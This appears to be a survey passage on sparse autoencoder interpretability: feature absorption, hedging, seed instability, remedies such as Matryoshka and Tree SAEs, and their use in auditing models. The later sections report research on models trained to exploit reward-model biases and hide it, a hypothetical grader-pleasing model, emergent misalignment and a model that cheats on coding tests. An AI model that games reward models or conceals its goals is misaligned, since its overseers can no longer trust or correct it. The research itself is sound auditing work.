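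Each latent is like a pile of sand. The size of the pile is the latent's share of the dictionary's total *energy*, which is the sum of the latents' average squared strengths. The calculation looks for the cheapest way to rearrange the first dictionary's piles into the second's, and it can divide one pile among several destinations. The cost of moving a unit of sand depends on how similarly the two latents fire:

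$$\text{cost} = 2\,(1-\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\operatorname{avg}(f\,g)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{avg}(f^2)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{avg}(g^2)}} .$$

Here *f* and *g* are how strongly the two latents fire on the same token, and "avg" is the average over all tokens. The cost is 0 if the strengths are always proportional and 2 if the latents never fire together. If a latent splits cleanly into four latents with equal energy, ρ is 0.5 for each of the four and the cost is 1. So splitting still counts as a difference, but each of the four latents receives a share of the original.

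Suvorikova and colleagues first compared five SAEs that differed only in their seeds, each with 64 latents and trained on a very small model of children's stories. The average cost between pairs was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families, about what would result if every latent split cleanly into four. These figures partly reflect the method, which spreads out the matches between latents slightly to make the solution unique and stable, so even comparing an SAE with itself gives a cost above zero.

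Two latents from different SAEs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On the family stories, 98.75 percent of the first latent's energy was matched to the second, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the second latent's energy. Someone who compared labels would probably call them the same feature, although almost half of the second latent's energy corresponds to other latents in the first SAE.

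The researchers also compared SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 latents for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model. The weakest latents, which had 10 percent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the measured difference between the SAEs. The strongest, which had half the energy, accounted for only 16 to 29 percent. Approval from graders is rare in ordinary text, so a latent for it might well be among the weak ones, where SAEs tend to differ most.

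Optimal transport could in principle help reveal absorption. In an idealized case, one dictionary represents a parent and child separately while the other absorbs the parent. The fraction of the parent latent's sand that moves to the absorbing latent then equals the fraction of its energy that the other dictionary has absorbed. For the approval latent that missed the graders, this would be one fifth. In a full dictionary, however, the same sand could also move to thousands of other latents, so the result would be harder to interpret.

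### Two accounts of the same goal

These results suggest that two dictionaries could reconstruct a model's activations equally well but split the same goal into different parts. One auditor might find "approval" and "grader", while another, whose SAE was trained from a different seed, might find "high marks" and "pleasing the reader". The first auditor might then expect the model to stop seeking approval once nobody was grading it, while the second might expect it to try to please any reader.

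Ablation might not settle the disagreement, because both auditors could find that their latents affect the model's choices. No study has compared dictionaries on a goal this way, so the example is an inference from results on ordinary latents. The seriousness of the problem would depend on how many latents recur across dictionaries and whether they include the parts of a goal.

### How many latents recur

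Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 percent of latents recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. With more training, the share of latents that rarely recurred fell to about 8 percent and then levelled off.

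Other studies give quite different figures:

| Study | Model and dictionary width | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 3,072 | 94% in a second run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU SAEs | GPT-2, 16,384 | 76–81% in nearly every run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, TopK SAEs | GPT-2, 16,384 | 52% in nearly every run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, about 32,000 | 42% in a second run |
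| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | 30% in a second run |

The models, widths and types of SAE all differ across the studies, and Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test that also required the encoder directions to match. Like Gerasimov and colleagues, they found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. But in the GPT-2 experiments, the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance, at 83 to 86 percent, than a TopK SAE of comparable sparsity, which explained 89 percent.

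The latents that recur also seem to matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more of the unstable latents because those fire less often. Among labels for unstable latents, 39 percent mentioned substrings, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, whose labels more often concerned phrases and broader meanings. Few latents were stable in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability appears to depend on structure the model has learned.

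As a group, even the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although each run divided the region differently. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. The 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. By analogy, two SAEs might cover the same region containing approval and grading but divide it into different latents.

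Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should make consistency across runs a standard requirement for SAEs. After selecting training settings for consistency, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The average was 0.96 for the most frequent latents and 0.51 for the rarest, so consistency is again lower for rare concepts.

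Their experiments also show that two SAEs can disagree even when both have found the right features. In artificial data with 80 known features, SAEs with 160 latents matched the known features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched one another with an average of only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could represent the same feature, and different runs learned different ones. Disagreement between wide dictionaries is therefore weaker evidence against the existence of a correct feature list than it appears.

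Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem from earlier work on sparse representations. Only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its latents, if every input is an exact sum of at most *k* directions, no two such sums are equal, and the data contain enough different combinations of directions. Nested features don't supply enough combinations, because the child feature never occurs without its parent. In the toy model of absorption, both the correct dictionary and the absorbed one rebuild every input exactly.

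Latents that recur across runs aren't necessarily the right parts either. Absorption lowers the loss, so every run might produce an "approval" latent that stays off for graders. The usual similarity threshold of 0.7 is also lenient, because a latent that combines "approval" and "grader" equally would barely pass as a match for "approval" alone.

### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the SAE width that works best for the task, rather than give up on SAEs. They used single latents to detect known properties in eight data sets, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. Accuracy changed with width differently across the data sets, and no single width was best for all of them, but a researcher with labelled examples could choose a suitable one.

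An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such examples for comparing widths. A combined goal may also have no single best width. A narrow dictionary might have a good general latent for approval but none for graders, while a wide one might have a latent for graders but split or absorb approval. The auditor could take one latent from each dictionary, but would still have to test on the model itself whether the two belong to the same goal.

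## The view that better training can recover the parts

An auditor wouldn't have to choose a single width if one dictionary could hold both a general latent for approval and a specific latent for high scores from graders, and both fired whenever both applied. Researchers who are more optimistic about SAEs think current dictionaries fail at this because they are trained on the wrong objective. The toy models of absorption support this diagnosis, because only the pressure for sparsity favoured the wrong dictionary, and a different objective could favour the right one. Bussmann and colleagues, who developed the best-known remedy, argue that the errors come from short-sighted training objectives, not fundamental limits.

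### Matryoshka SAEs

Their remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and training requires several *prefixes* of the dictionary (the first few thousand latents, the first several thousand, and so on) to reconstruct the input without help from later latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used a dictionary of 65,536 latents and five prefixes, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. The encoder computes every latent's strength once. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector five times, using one more group of latents each time. Training minimizes the sum of the five errors:

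$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of prefix sizes, and the last term helps keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. The BatchTopK rule enforces sparsity.

The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last group contributes to only one. The smallest prefix can't hold every specific concept, so training tends to fill it with general ones that help on many inputs. If a general latent switched off whenever a specific one fired, prefixes that include the general latent but not the specific one would lose the general one's contribution.

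The family of SAEs from the absorption proof shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a small prefix contains the parent's latent and only the full dictionary contains the child's. On an input with both features, the parent's latent has strength 1 − δ, so the small prefix has a squared error of 1 + δ², while the full reconstruction is exact. Absorption adds δ² to the loss on each such input. If both levels also have a sparsity penalty with weight λ, absorption lowers the total penalty by 2λδ, and the loss is lowest at δ = λ. With λ at 0.1, the parent's latent loses a tenth of its strength, whereas an ordinary SAE from the same family would absorb the parent completely.

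Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data in which features formed a tree and each child occurred only with its parent. Parent latents switched off in a standard SAE when their children were present, but stayed on in the Matryoshka SAE, whose decoder directions closely matched the true features. The Matryoshka SAE had an advantage in this comparison because its training adjusted the sparsity penalty to match the true average number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model.

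The same pattern appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a standard dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its more general latent for female words still fired on the name.

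On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the standard SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 percent compared with 72 percent), and it took about 50 percent longer to train.

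Variations on the design suggest that the nested errors cause the improvement. When the researchers gave the smaller prefixes less weight, or used three prefixes instead of five, the reconstructions preserved more of Gemma's performance but absorption got worse. With ten prefixes, absorption fell slightly further, but the reconstructions and labels got worse.

However, the nested errors protect a general latent from absorption only if some prefix contains it without the specific latent. The last group in the Gemma dictionary has 34,816 latents, more than half the total. If "approval" and "high score from a grader" were both in that group, no prefix would separate them, and absorption would reduce the loss as much as it does in a standard SAE. Latents for first letters probably come early in the order because first letters are so common, but a concept that is rare in ordinary text, such as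 "grader", might not get an early latent. This is an inference from the loss, and the first-letter results don't test it.

### How researchers score composition

Bussmann and colleagues also wanted to know whether their latents were less likely to combine several concepts. For each latent, they found the other latent with the most similar decoder direction, and they averaged these highest similarities over the dictionary:

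$$\text{composition} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\;\max_{j \neq i}\;\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

A lower score is supposed to mean less composition. In the example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with separate latents for three colours and three shapes scores 0, while one with nine combined latents scores 0.5 because "blue square" shares half its content with "blue circle".

This measure can miss the case that matters most for the approval-seeking model, in which a dictionary has one latent for approval from graders and no other latent that involves approval or graders. No other latent then has a similar direction, so this one looks like a simple part. High scores are also ambiguous, because complete absorption gives the parent's and child's latents a similarity of 0.71 even though the dictionary has a latent for each, and some of the model's own features may have similar directions.

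A very low score isn't evidence that the parts are correct either. In Gemma 2 2B's activation space, 65,536 random directions would score about 0.09, lower than any standard or Matryoshka SAE of this width in the comparisons below.

Meta-SAEs, which approximate latents using simpler parts, provide a second check. At the largest dictionary size tested, they explained 55 percent of the variance in a standard SAE's decoder directions and 42 percent in a Matryoshka SAE's. Like the similarity scores, this indicates that the Matryoshka latents overlap less, but they still share a good deal of structure.

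### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder computes all the strengths at once from the original activation vector. Their SAE uses *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time:

1. Compare the vector with every decoder direction and choose the direction with the largest dot product.
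2. Subtract that direction's contribution from the vector.
3. Repeat the comparison on what is left, called the *residual*, for a set number of steps.

After each subtraction, the residual is at right angles to the direction just chosen. If the encoder has accounted for "animal", for instance, the residual contains what is specific to dogs, and the next step can add a latent for that.

Costa and colleagues compared the methods on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a two-level tree. Standard SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this but gave siblings (children of the same parent) directions that pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true directions. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of relation, but it also distorted the tree when the siblings' true directions were very similar.

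Costa and colleagues then tested their matching pursuit SAE on four models that process images. In all four, it explained more of the variance than the other SAEs did at the same sparsity. In models trained on both images and captions, standard SAEs tended to learn separate latents for the two, while the matching pursuit SAE found more latents that responded to both. This is encouraging for concepts that ordinary SAEs split by context. But the researchers present their results on language models as preliminary, and say they weren't trying to propose a superior kind of SAE.

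In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) later compared several kinds of SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 latents. The matching pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions but did worse than standard TopK SAEs on splitting, absorption and composition.

The composition result may partly reflect how composition was measured. Costa and colleagues had found that the directions in a matching pursuit dictionary are more similar to each other overall than those in other SAEs, but that the directions used together on one input are less similar. The composition score is computed over the whole dictionary, so it reflects the higher overall similarity but misses the lower similarity among directions used together.

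The way the encoder chooses latents might explain the splitting and absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "blue", one for "square" and one for the combination. A blue square has a dot product of 1 with each part and about 1.41 with the combination, so the encoder chooses the combination first. Once it subtracts that direction, nothing is left for the "blue" and "square" latents to reconstruct. Looking at the residual helps only if the dictionary hasn't already learned the wrong directions.

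### Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. They arrange the latents in layers and assign each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent also fires:

$$f_i^{*}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_i(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ is active on } \mathbf{x} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

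Like a Matryoshka SAE, a Tree SAE must reconstruct the input from the first layer alone, then from the first two, and so on. During training, the method periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that need more children, because a latent with an unsuitable parent may never fire. In one test with four layers, this step reduced the share of inactive latents in the third layer from 8 percent to almost zero.

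The rule prevents complete absorption between a parent and its assigned child. If "high score from a grader" is a child of "approval", it can't fire while "approval" is off. But the rule doesn't prevent partial absorption, because a parent that fires very weakly still counts as active.

The rule also does not ensure that the parent's and child's concepts are related. One latent in a Tree SAE fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child when judged by which latents fire together, because the time latent also fired weakly on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore proposed a second condition. They train a probe to detect when the child fires, and require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to be similar to the probe's direction. The political latent failed this test, while two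 latents for specific kinds of time expression passed.

Across several levels of sparsity, Tree SAEs had splitting and absorption scores close to those of Matryoshka SAEs, slightly worse composition scores and better reconstructions. With a smaller dictionary of about 6,000 latents, they did better on all three errors. They also found considerably more parent and child pairs that met both conditions. This last comparison somewhat favours Tree SAEs, because Cao and colleagues designed both the conditions and a training loss meant to satisfy them. The researchers acknowledge that Tree SAEs have more inactive latents than other types, and that some of their assigned pairs fail the second condition.

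Combined goals are also a problem, because a tree gives each latent only one parent. "Approval from graders" belongs under both "approval" and "grader", and neither is a special case of the other. If the tree placed the combination under "approval", the rule would keep the approval latent on, but the combination could still absorb "grader". This follows from the design, though no experiment has tested it.

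### Penalizing latents that share a feature

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that absorption and splitting persist because the usual sparsity rules apply to one input at a time. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularization, adds a penalty that depends on how latents behave across a batch of inputs.

Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 on four inputs. One latent could represent it on all four, or two latents could cover two inputs each. An L1 penalty is 4 in both cases. The new penalty treats each latent's strengths across the batch as a vector and adds up the vectors' lengths, so it is lower for the single latent (√4 = 2) than for the pair (√2 + √2 ≈ 2.83).

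Applied to every pair of latents, the penalty would merge unrelated concepts. The method therefore compares each latent only with its nearest neighbour, the latent whose decoder direction is most similar, and weights the penalty by that similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C}^2\text{R}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \rho_i^{\,2}\,\big(\lVert \mathbf{z}_i\rVert + \lVert \mathbf{z}_{j(i)}\rVert\big)$$

Here **z**ᵢ lists latent *i*'s strengths across the batch, *j*(*i*) is the nearest neighbour of latent *i*, and ρᵢ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' decoder directions, or zero if the similarity is negative.

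If 25 inputs contain a parent feature and five of them also contain its child, the two lengths add up to 7.24 with one latent per feature. Complete absorption raises the sum to 7.63, so the penalty discourages it. But the sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the child's latent has absorbed a third of the parent's strength, so the lengths alone would encourage mild absorption. The factor ρ² corrects this if the true directions are at right angles, because the whole penalty is then zero when each latent matches its own feature.

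Jin and colleagues prove that the lengths discourage absorption once the absorption exceeds a threshold. This threshold falls as the parent becomes more common relative to the child's own contribution. Of the 4,555 cases of absorption they examined in trained SAEs, 88 percent were above the threshold. They also note that, because of the similarity factor, the penalty may suppress a difference that ought to be there when two of the model's own features have fairly similar directions.

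They compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents, an average of 100 active latents and five training runs. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of the latents' strengths.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Latents per first letter | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
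| Composition score | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| Preservation of the model's output (1 is perfect) | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.963 |

C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption without worsening reconstruction, but Matryoshka SAEs removed more. The difference in absorption between C²R and OrtSAE was within the uncertainty of the runs. Standard SAEs showed much less absorption in this test than in Bussmann and colleagues' test, where fewer latents were active and the training text was different.

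C²R's composition score needs the most caution. The similarity it measures is also a factor in the training penalty, so an improvement was almost guaranteed. The score of 0.099 is close to that of random directions, which shows that the latents overlap about as little as they would by chance, but not that each one represents a single concept.

The benefits carried over to larger models, but not uniformly. On Llama 3 8B, C²R reduced the absorption rate from 0.147 to 0.041. On Qwen3-8B, the standard SAE's rate was only 0.007, which left little to improve.

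A test of the method's components shows that no single score is enough, because choosing a dictionary by absorption or labels alone would have meant choosing a worse one. When the researchers applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, the absorption rate fell to 0.026, less than half the figure for the full method, but the composition score rose to 0.57 and the reconstructions got worse. When they removed the similarity factor, the labels predicted the latents' behaviour with 99 percent accuracy, the highest of any version, but the preservation score dropped from 0.96 to 0.84.

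The penalty also grows with how often and how strongly latents fire, so it might give rare concepts little protection. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that rare letters such as Q and X had no more absorption than common ones. But they tested a standard BatchTopK SAE, so the result doesn't show how well C²R protects rare concepts.

A different proposal builds on Matryoshka SAEs by keeping latents that repeatedly prove useful. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, each cycle trains an SAE, selects the latents that contribute most to the language model's next-word predictions, and starts again with only their encoder directions fixed. After seven cycles, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. New SAEs built around them had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but their labels became much less reliable at the lowest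 L0. Selection by next-word prediction also favours concepts that matter throughout ordinary text, which might not include the parts of an unusual goal.

### Feature hedging

The main objection to these remedies is that preventing absorption can instead cause feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains why this happens and finds that Matryoshka SAEs are prone to it. Chanin also led the study that identified absorption.

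The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent and two features, a parent with direction **u** and a child with direction **v**, at right angles. The parent occurs alone with probability *p* and with the child with probability *q*. Ideally, the latent would represent the parent and ignore the child. To see what training prefers, let the encoder and decoder use the same direction of length one,

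$$\mathbf{d} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{u} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{v},$$

so that θ = 0 is the parent alone and θ = 45° is an equal mixture of parent and child. The reconstruction is the part of the input that lies along **d**. When only the parent is present, the squared error is sin²θ. When both are present, it is 1 − sin 2θ. The average error is therefore

$$E(\theta) = p\,\sin^2\theta + q\,(1-\sin 2\theta), \qquad \text{which is lowest at}\quad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{p}.$$

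The best direction always lies between the pure parent and the equal mixture. A small turn from the parent toward the child barely affects the first error but quickly reduces the second, and a small turn from the equal mixture back toward the parent reduces the first error while barely affecting the second.

If the parent appears alone on 20 percent of inputs and with the child on another 5 percent, θ is about 13 degrees. The latent then contains the child at 0.24 times the parent's strength, and the average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. This ratio agrees well with the value of about a quarter in the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained at these frequencies. If the child is present three out of every four times the parent appears, the calculated ratio rises to 0.85.

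A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without the mixing. Giving the SAE a second latent would let it represent the child, but then it could absorb the parent. The two errors differ in most other respects too:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error, with too few latents |
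| The child feature | Has its own latent | Has no latent |
| The parent's latent when the child is present | Fires weakly or not at all | Fires more strongly |
| Where the parent's latent is wrong | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| In a wider dictionary | Gets worse | Gets milder |

Hedging also requires only correlation, and the correlation can be negative. When two features occurred together less often than chance would predict, the single latent included a negative amount of the second feature. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent for approval but none for graders, and its training text rarely mentions graders alongside approval. The approval latent might then subtract some of the "grader" direction and fire more weakly on approval from graders. To an auditor, this would look much like partial absorption. When the SAE had two latents, it recovered both positively and negatively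 correlated features correctly, so the shortage of latents caused the hedging.

To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been carrying parts of the features that the new ones represent, their decoder directions should lose those parts. They measured this change, subtracted the amount expected for random directions, and compared the result with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was most severe in dictionaries with about 4,000 latents or fewer. It declined with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width they tested.

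In one example, they added a single latent to an SAE that had 8,192 latents. The new latent learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was the one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly for such links. The old latent had apparently been encoding part of the more specific concept of a style sheet link.

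The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct every input with a small share of the latents, so it is prone to hedging for the same reason as a narrow SAE. Hedging might also explain the distorted siblings that Costa and colleagues observed. If a parent's latent contains a little of each of its three children, the latent for one child has to subtract the other two, so the siblings' directions point partly away from one another.

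Chanin and colleagues suggest balancing the two errors. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so in the right proportion the two could cancel out. Their *balance Matryoshka SAE* gives each prefix's loss its own weight. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the small prefix produced nearly perfect latents. When the children were present on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best setting, the parent's latent still hedged the most common child and was partly absorbed by the rarest. If approval seldom comes from graders in the SAE's training text, approval from graders would be like the rarest child.

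The researchers trained ten SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for each setting. When they gave each prefix 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, the SAEs did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in several tests, including splitting, and absorption stayed low. On another test of how well the latents separate concepts, SAEs with heavier weights on the small prefixes scored better, and the researchers could not explain why the results disagreed. They expect both errors to remain to some degree.

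Hedging with a child feature is probably the milder error for someone reading a list of active latents. The approval latent would still fire on a high score from a grader, so approval would stay on the list. At the frequencies in the example, it would fire about a quarter more strongly than on other approval. Experiments on the latent would be less reliable, since setting it to zero would also remove some of the "grader" direction. If graders sometimes appear without approval, a hedged approval latent could fire in those cases too.

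### What the benchmarks test

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of its eight measures, especially with between 40 and 200 active latents. Apart from reconstruction and the quality of labels, the measures cover fairly simple targets:

- the first letters of words
- whether a text belongs to a category, such as a profession, a sentiment or a programming language
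- facts about a city, where the aim is to change the country that a model assigns to Paris without changing the language spoken there
- knowledge of biology, which the test tries to remove without harming other knowledge
- whether latents can separate one concept from another, including a person's profession from their gender

The test with profession and gender is the most relevant to a combined goal, because an auditor who wanted to separate "approval" from "grader" would face a similar problem. The test starts with a classifier trained on data in which profession and gender always coincide, so the classifier learns to rely on both. The researchers then set the gender latents to zero and measure how well the classifier identifies professions. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.117, C²R 0.105 and standard BatchTopK SAEs 0.035, so the remedies seem to make correlated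 concepts easier to separate. But the test uses labels to choose which latents to remove, and an auditor who doesn't suspect that graders matter has no such labels. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler methods without SAEs did better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

None of the studies of these remedies tested them on a goal. Their closest test of a target with many parts used board games. Bussmann and colleagues evaluated SAEs on models trained only on chess or Othello, where the correct description of the position is known. They measured how well the latents matched known properties of the board and how much of the position could be rebuilt from them. Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage over four other types, and they did somewhat worse when 150 or more latents were active. The researchers give less weight to this result because the chess model's activation vectors have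 only 512 entries, so 150 latents are a large share of its capacity. Even so, the large gains on first letters did not carry over to board positions. Bolik and colleagues' results for Matryoshka SAEs on phrases such as "yellow shovel" are consistent with this.

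## The view that a goal can be found without its exact parts

An auditor might be able to find a goal even with a faulty dictionary. On this view, the auditor only needs an interpretability tool for ideas about what to test, and can then check those ideas with experiments on the model's behaviour. A wrong or missing latent slows the auditor down but need not lead to a wrong conclusion.

In the earlier example of three latents with a recall of 80 percent and independent misses, all three fire on only 51 percent of the relevant inputs, but at least one fires on 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Absorption harms a search for leads less than it harms an inventory, because the latent that replaces "approval" is still on the list. An auditor who found only "grading rubric" could change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues did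 this with versions of o3 without looking inside them.

An auditor with a lead on a model's goal still needs a test that can distinguish that goal from similar ones. If the model is trying to please graders but the auditor's list lacks "grader", the auditor might test only whether the model tries to please users. That test would confirm the wrong goal on any task where users and graders want the same thing. Experiments can correct the list only if the auditor thinks of the alternative it left out.

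### A model with a planted goal

Researchers can check this view on models that they have given a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe this as a good test of whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model.

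*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that does whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training, in place of a human grader. The Haiku model's goal was close to that of the approval-seeking model.

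Training instilled the goal in two stages. The first stage trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The second stage fine-tuned the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

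This combined goal involves reward models, their errors and the model's own answers, as well as how they relate, with the model exploiting the errors to raise its score. An auditor who found all 47 habits would still not have found the goal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents as auditors, they counted a report as successful only if it established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

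It is unclear how much SAE latents contributed to finding this structure. Auditing agents that Bricken and others had earlier built for the same model could succeed with an SAE trained on the data used to make the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, and that it may miss concepts that are rare in its training text or that a model pieces together from many documents.

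They then trained an SAE on general text only. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. This closely resembles the split approval latent, but the cause is probably different, because the SAE's training text contained no discussion of the general concept. These SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success, whichever other tools they were combined with.

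Composition may even have helped in other work on this model. Earlier research at Anthropic had found a latent for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint. Because this latent combines "reward model" with "bias", it gives an auditor a better lead than a latent for either concept alone, which would have many innocent explanations.

Searching the training text was the most direct way to find the goal. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the fictional paper almost immediately. They did better than agents that could search all the training data, which spent most of their effort on the fine-tuning examples, apparently because they assumed misalignment starts there.

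Most of the goal's structure therefore seems to have come from documents that described it explicitly. The fictional paper stated which errors reward models make, and a latent or a search term only had to lead the auditor to that paper. This supports the claim that an auditor can manage without a correct inventory, but it is weaker evidence about a model that learned to seek approval through reinforcement learning, because its training data might contain no document that describes the goal.

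### One latent for a broad disposition

OpenAI researchers found a useful lead in a case where no document described the result. The case was *emergent misalignment*, discovered by Betley and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. For example, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

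In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased. They tested the top 1,000 by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. Ten latents stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave while its answers stayed mostly coherent. Subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

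The strongest of the ten fired on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice, including their other behavior.

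This did not require the dictionary to match the model's features exactly. Three of the other latents concerned sarcasm: one fired on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, one on sarcasm in reported speech and one on sarcasm from fictional characters. They could be pieces of one concept that the dictionary split. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their latents were much more alike than those of random latents, but not the same. They could steer with each latent without settling whether GPT-4o has one feature for sarcasm or several.

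By the same reasoning, a comparison of two models should still work despite absorption. If training made a model seek approval from graders while the "approval" latent stayed off on graded work, the latent that had absorbed approval would become more active, and steering with it would add both directions. Splitting could do more harm, because if five latents each covered one of five equally common kinds of work, each one's average activity would rise only a fifth as much as a single general latent's, and all five might fall outside the top 1,000. The study did not measure either error, so both points are inferences.

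The toxic persona latent also gave early warning of misbehaviour. It was clearly more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared once 25 percent of the health advice data or 75 percent of the code data was bad. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive on other tests.

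But a disposition is less specific than a goal. "Toxic persona" describes a kind of character, not an outcome that the model is trying to bring about. Steering with this latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though steering with the latent for sarcasm in reported speech could produce such errors. Models fine-tuned on different data showed different mixes of misbehavior. Those trained on insecure code, for instance, were more likely to mention a desire for control. No single latent reproduced any of these mixes. Wang and colleagues think that explaining such differences may require tracing how the latents interact.

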